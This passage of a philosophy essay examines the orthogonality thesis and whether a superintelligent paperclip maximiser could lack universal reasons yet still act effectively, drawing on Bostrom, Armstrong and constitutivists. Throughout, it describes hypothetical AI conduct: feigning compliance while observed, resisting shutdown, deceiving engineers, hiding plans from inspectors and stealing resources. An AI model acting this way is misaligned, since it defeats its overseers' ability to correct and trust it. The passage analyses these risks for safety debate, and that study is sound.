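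Ferrero also discusses someone who plays chess at gunpoint, going through the motions but ready to make an illegal move as soon as that would help. A maximiser might go along with the practice of giving reasons in the same way while people were watching it. Ferrero points out that pretending is itself something agents do, so a maximiser that pretends on purpose is an agent and is subject to the standards that apply to every agent. These standards may be too thin to include any respect for other people. Ferrero leaves open whether anyone can derive substantive norms from the nature of agency, and his reply to Enoch doesn't depend on the answer.

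A maximiser that wanted to justify itself could use Enoch's answer about inescapable activities. It could say that even if it can never stop being an agent, this gives the norms of agency no authority over it. But a single-minded maximiser doesn't want to justify itself, so it loses nothing if Enoch is wrong.

Silverstein thinks squirrels have no reasons for action, because nothing they do is action for a reason. If the maximiser isn't an agent either, then on his view it has no reason to stop making paperclips. We would have plenty of reasons to stop it, but we couldn't accuse it of ignoring any. Oddly, then, the more severe verdict, that the maximiser is no agent, gives it no reason to change. It could have such a reason only if it is an agent but an irrational one, and it would then have that reason even if it ignored it.

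### Why Bostrom writes about intelligence

Bostrom stated the orthogonality thesis in terms of intelligence instead of rationality because some philosophers use "rationality" in a richer sense. He grants for the sake of argument that objective moral facts exist, that any fully rational agent would understand them, and that anyone who fully understood them would act on them. The thesis could still be true, because a machine might be excellent at prediction and planning but lack whatever else full rationality requires.

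Bostrom chose the narrower concept because he wanted to know what different kinds of systems would do. A system can fail important normative standards and still have a great deal of power. He lists three ways to predict the behaviour of a superintelligence:

1. If its designers are competent, we can expect it to pursue the goal they gave it.
2. If they made it by copying a human brain, it may have inherited that person's motives.
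3. Even if we know little about its goal, we can expect it to do what would help with almost any goal, such as protecting itself.

The first method predicts that a maximiser built by competent engineers will make paperclips, and the third predicts that it will resist being switched off. Neither prediction depends on whether the maximiser's reasons are universal.

### Armstrong's efficient machines

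Stuart Armstrong takes the restriction further in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He thinks even "intelligence" has too many connotations, and uses it to mean efficiency, the ability to solve problems effectively with limited knowledge and resources. He treats goals similarly. If a system ends up making ice cream from very different starting positions, ice cream is among its goals, whatever happens inside it. Nobody expects a cruise missile to refuse to explode because people will die, and Armstrong asks whether an extremely smart bomb would be any different.

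Armstrong begins with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that earns as much as possible of whatever reward it is given. If it is rewarded for paperclips, it pursues paperclips. No computer can run AIXI, but Armstrong imagines giving a similar super-agent the job of designing an efficient paperclip maker that could exist in our world. Anyone who thinks no such machine is possible must hold that even this designer would fail, and that a highly motivated human society with a million years and huge resources would fail too. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong.

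Whether we could build a paperclip maximiser is a further question. Armstrong suggests starting with an AI that resembles a charity worker obsessed with saving the lives of people they never meet, and replacing "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips". He admits this is speculative. Another method is to combine a capable planner, whose overriding goal is to survive, with a simple program that counts paperclips and erases the planner if the number doesn't rise fast enough. The planner values paperclips only as a means of survival, but the combined system pursues them with all the planner's skill.

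To argue that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible, Armstrong imagines an oracle, a machine that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Suppose a much simpler machine asks the oracle how many paperclips each of three plans would produce, gets the answers 40,000, 65,000 and 10,000, and carries out the second plan. Together the two machines are a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, so anyone who thinks one is impossible must also think nobody could build an oracle. A Kantian might reply that a truly rational oracle would refuse to answer, but then the builders would look for one that was less rational in this sense and just as accurate.

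This example also makes the dispute about agency look less urgent. The oracle only answers questions, and the simpler machine only picks the largest number. A Kantian could reasonably deny that either of them, or the pair together, wills anything, but the factory would still be built.

Armstrong argues that, for the machines we could build, high intelligence puts very few limits on an agent's final goals. He doesn't claim to have proved the stronger view that we could build a machine with any goal we like, and like Bostrom, he allows for exceptions, such as goals that are too complex to use. We can't tell from his argument how likely anyone is to build a paperclip maximiser. He sees the argument's practical use mainly as a warning to designers that intelligence alone won't give a machine good goals.

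### Does this win by definition?

One complaint is that Bostrom and Armstrong make their thesis true by definition. If "intelligence" means skill at pursuing any goal, it is hardly surprising that it can go with any goal. Armstrong partly agrees, saying that the thesis is trivially true of agents built with a separate utility function, because engineers can replace that function with another. He therefore spends most of his paper on systems without one, such as neural networks. He also accepts that people who deny that there are moral facts may find the thesis too obvious to need defending, but says people surprisingly often argue that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally.

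The definition only settles what the thesis is about. Whether a merely efficient system could run factories, deceive engineers and take control of most of the world's metal is still a factual question. Häggström disagrees with Müller and Cannon on this question of whether instrumental intelligence is enough to make a machine dangerous, and if it is, the machine would be just as dangerous under another name.

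Kantians can also make their conclusion true by definition. Armstrong notes that "all human-designed rational beings would follow the same morality" sounds plausible, while "all human-designed superefficient algorithms would accomplish the same task" sounds ridiculous. Much of the first sentence's appeal comes from the word "rational". Similarly, if we define action as requiring universal reasons, as Hooker and Kim do when they contrast action with mere behaviour, it follows that the maximiser doesn't act, but not that it will accomplish less.

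So a Kantian can be right that the maximiser's conduct is mere behaviour, like a hiccup, and a defender of the orthogonality thesis can also be right that this behaviour includes ordering parts, hiring workers and hiding its plans from inspectors. They disagree about what the maximiser will do only if the Kantian adds that a system without universal reasons couldn't do these things.

### Would a non-agent give itself away?

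Some constitutivists doubt that something could behave like an agent without being one. Ferrero thinks beings truly indifferent to the standards of agency would look like agents for long only in extraordinary circumstances. Silverstein mocks the idea of a shmagent that is just like an agent by comparing it to "shmess", a game just like chess except that it has no pieces, no board and different rules. He thinks a shmagent would at best resemble an animal that follows its desires. If they are right, and the maximiser isn't an agent, it should be too disorganised to carry out long plans.

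Whether they are right depends on what makes something an agent, and constitutivists disagree about that. For the philosopher James Dreier, agents are disposed to take what they recognise as the means to their ends. The maximiser has this disposition, and couldn't run a factory well without it. Velleman thinks agents aim to understand themselves. The maximiser needs an accurate picture of itself to plan, but it can value this picture purely as a means. Korsgaard's standards for agency include the categorical imperative. Violating the moral law that she thinks follows from this imperative wouldn't make the maximiser worse at estimating how much steel is in a bridge.

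To predict that the maximiser will fail, a constitutivist has to find a feature that competent planning requires and the maximiser lacks. Ferrero and Silverstein defend constitutivism in general, so they don't try to identify such a feature.

### From recognising incoherence to acting on it

The maximiser does have a motive to correct some kinds of incoherence. Suppose a software fault gave it circular preferences, and a trader was charging it one paperclip per swap for 10,000 swaps a day. Repairing the fault would save 10,000 paperclips a day, so the maximiser would repair it if it noticed the fault.

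Suppose the maximiser accepts a proof that stealing wire is incoherent because not everyone could do it. Stealing the wire will lead to a million paperclips, and buying it to 600,000. The proof doesn't change either number, so the maximiser steals the wire. The numbers might change if everyone else were about to steal too, but the theft is supposed to fail the universality test even when nobody else will copy it.

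The prediction that the machine will buy the wire assumes that it will notice the incoherence, that noticing it will lead the machine to do something about it, and that it will do so by giving up the theft. The first assumption is fairly plausible for a very intelligent machine. Häggström observes that humans seem more prone to reflect on their goals than less intelligent animals are, and that, by a wild extrapolation, a superintelligence would reflect even more. The third assumption is less certain, because a machine that disliked contradictions could also remove this one by denying, as many philosophers do, that choosing for itself means choosing for everyone.

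Universality arguments usually leave out the second assumption. Dung's superintelligence, which says that killing is wrong and kills anyway, illustrates what can happen without it. Bostrom's three methods of prediction suggest where a motive to avoid inconsistency could come from. Coherence is useful for almost any goal, which would explain why a machine avoids inconsistencies that get in the way of its goal, but not why it avoids the others. A machine copied from the brain of a conscientious person might inherit that person's discomfort with double standards, although Bostrom warns that the copying process could corrupt the person's values.

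The remaining possibility is that designers build the motive in. The explicit rules that Kim, Hooker and Donaldson propose would do this if a machine dropped every plan that failed their tests. We could then predict from its design that it would leave the wire alone. It might still value paperclips, but it would no longer be a paperclip maximiser, because it would sometimes reject the action that would produce the most. In a 2018 preprint, Hooker suggests that autonomy, in his ethical sense, may be the best option for a superintelligent machine. That gives designers a reason to try to build an autonomous machine, but it doesn't mean that a machine built for another purpose will become one.
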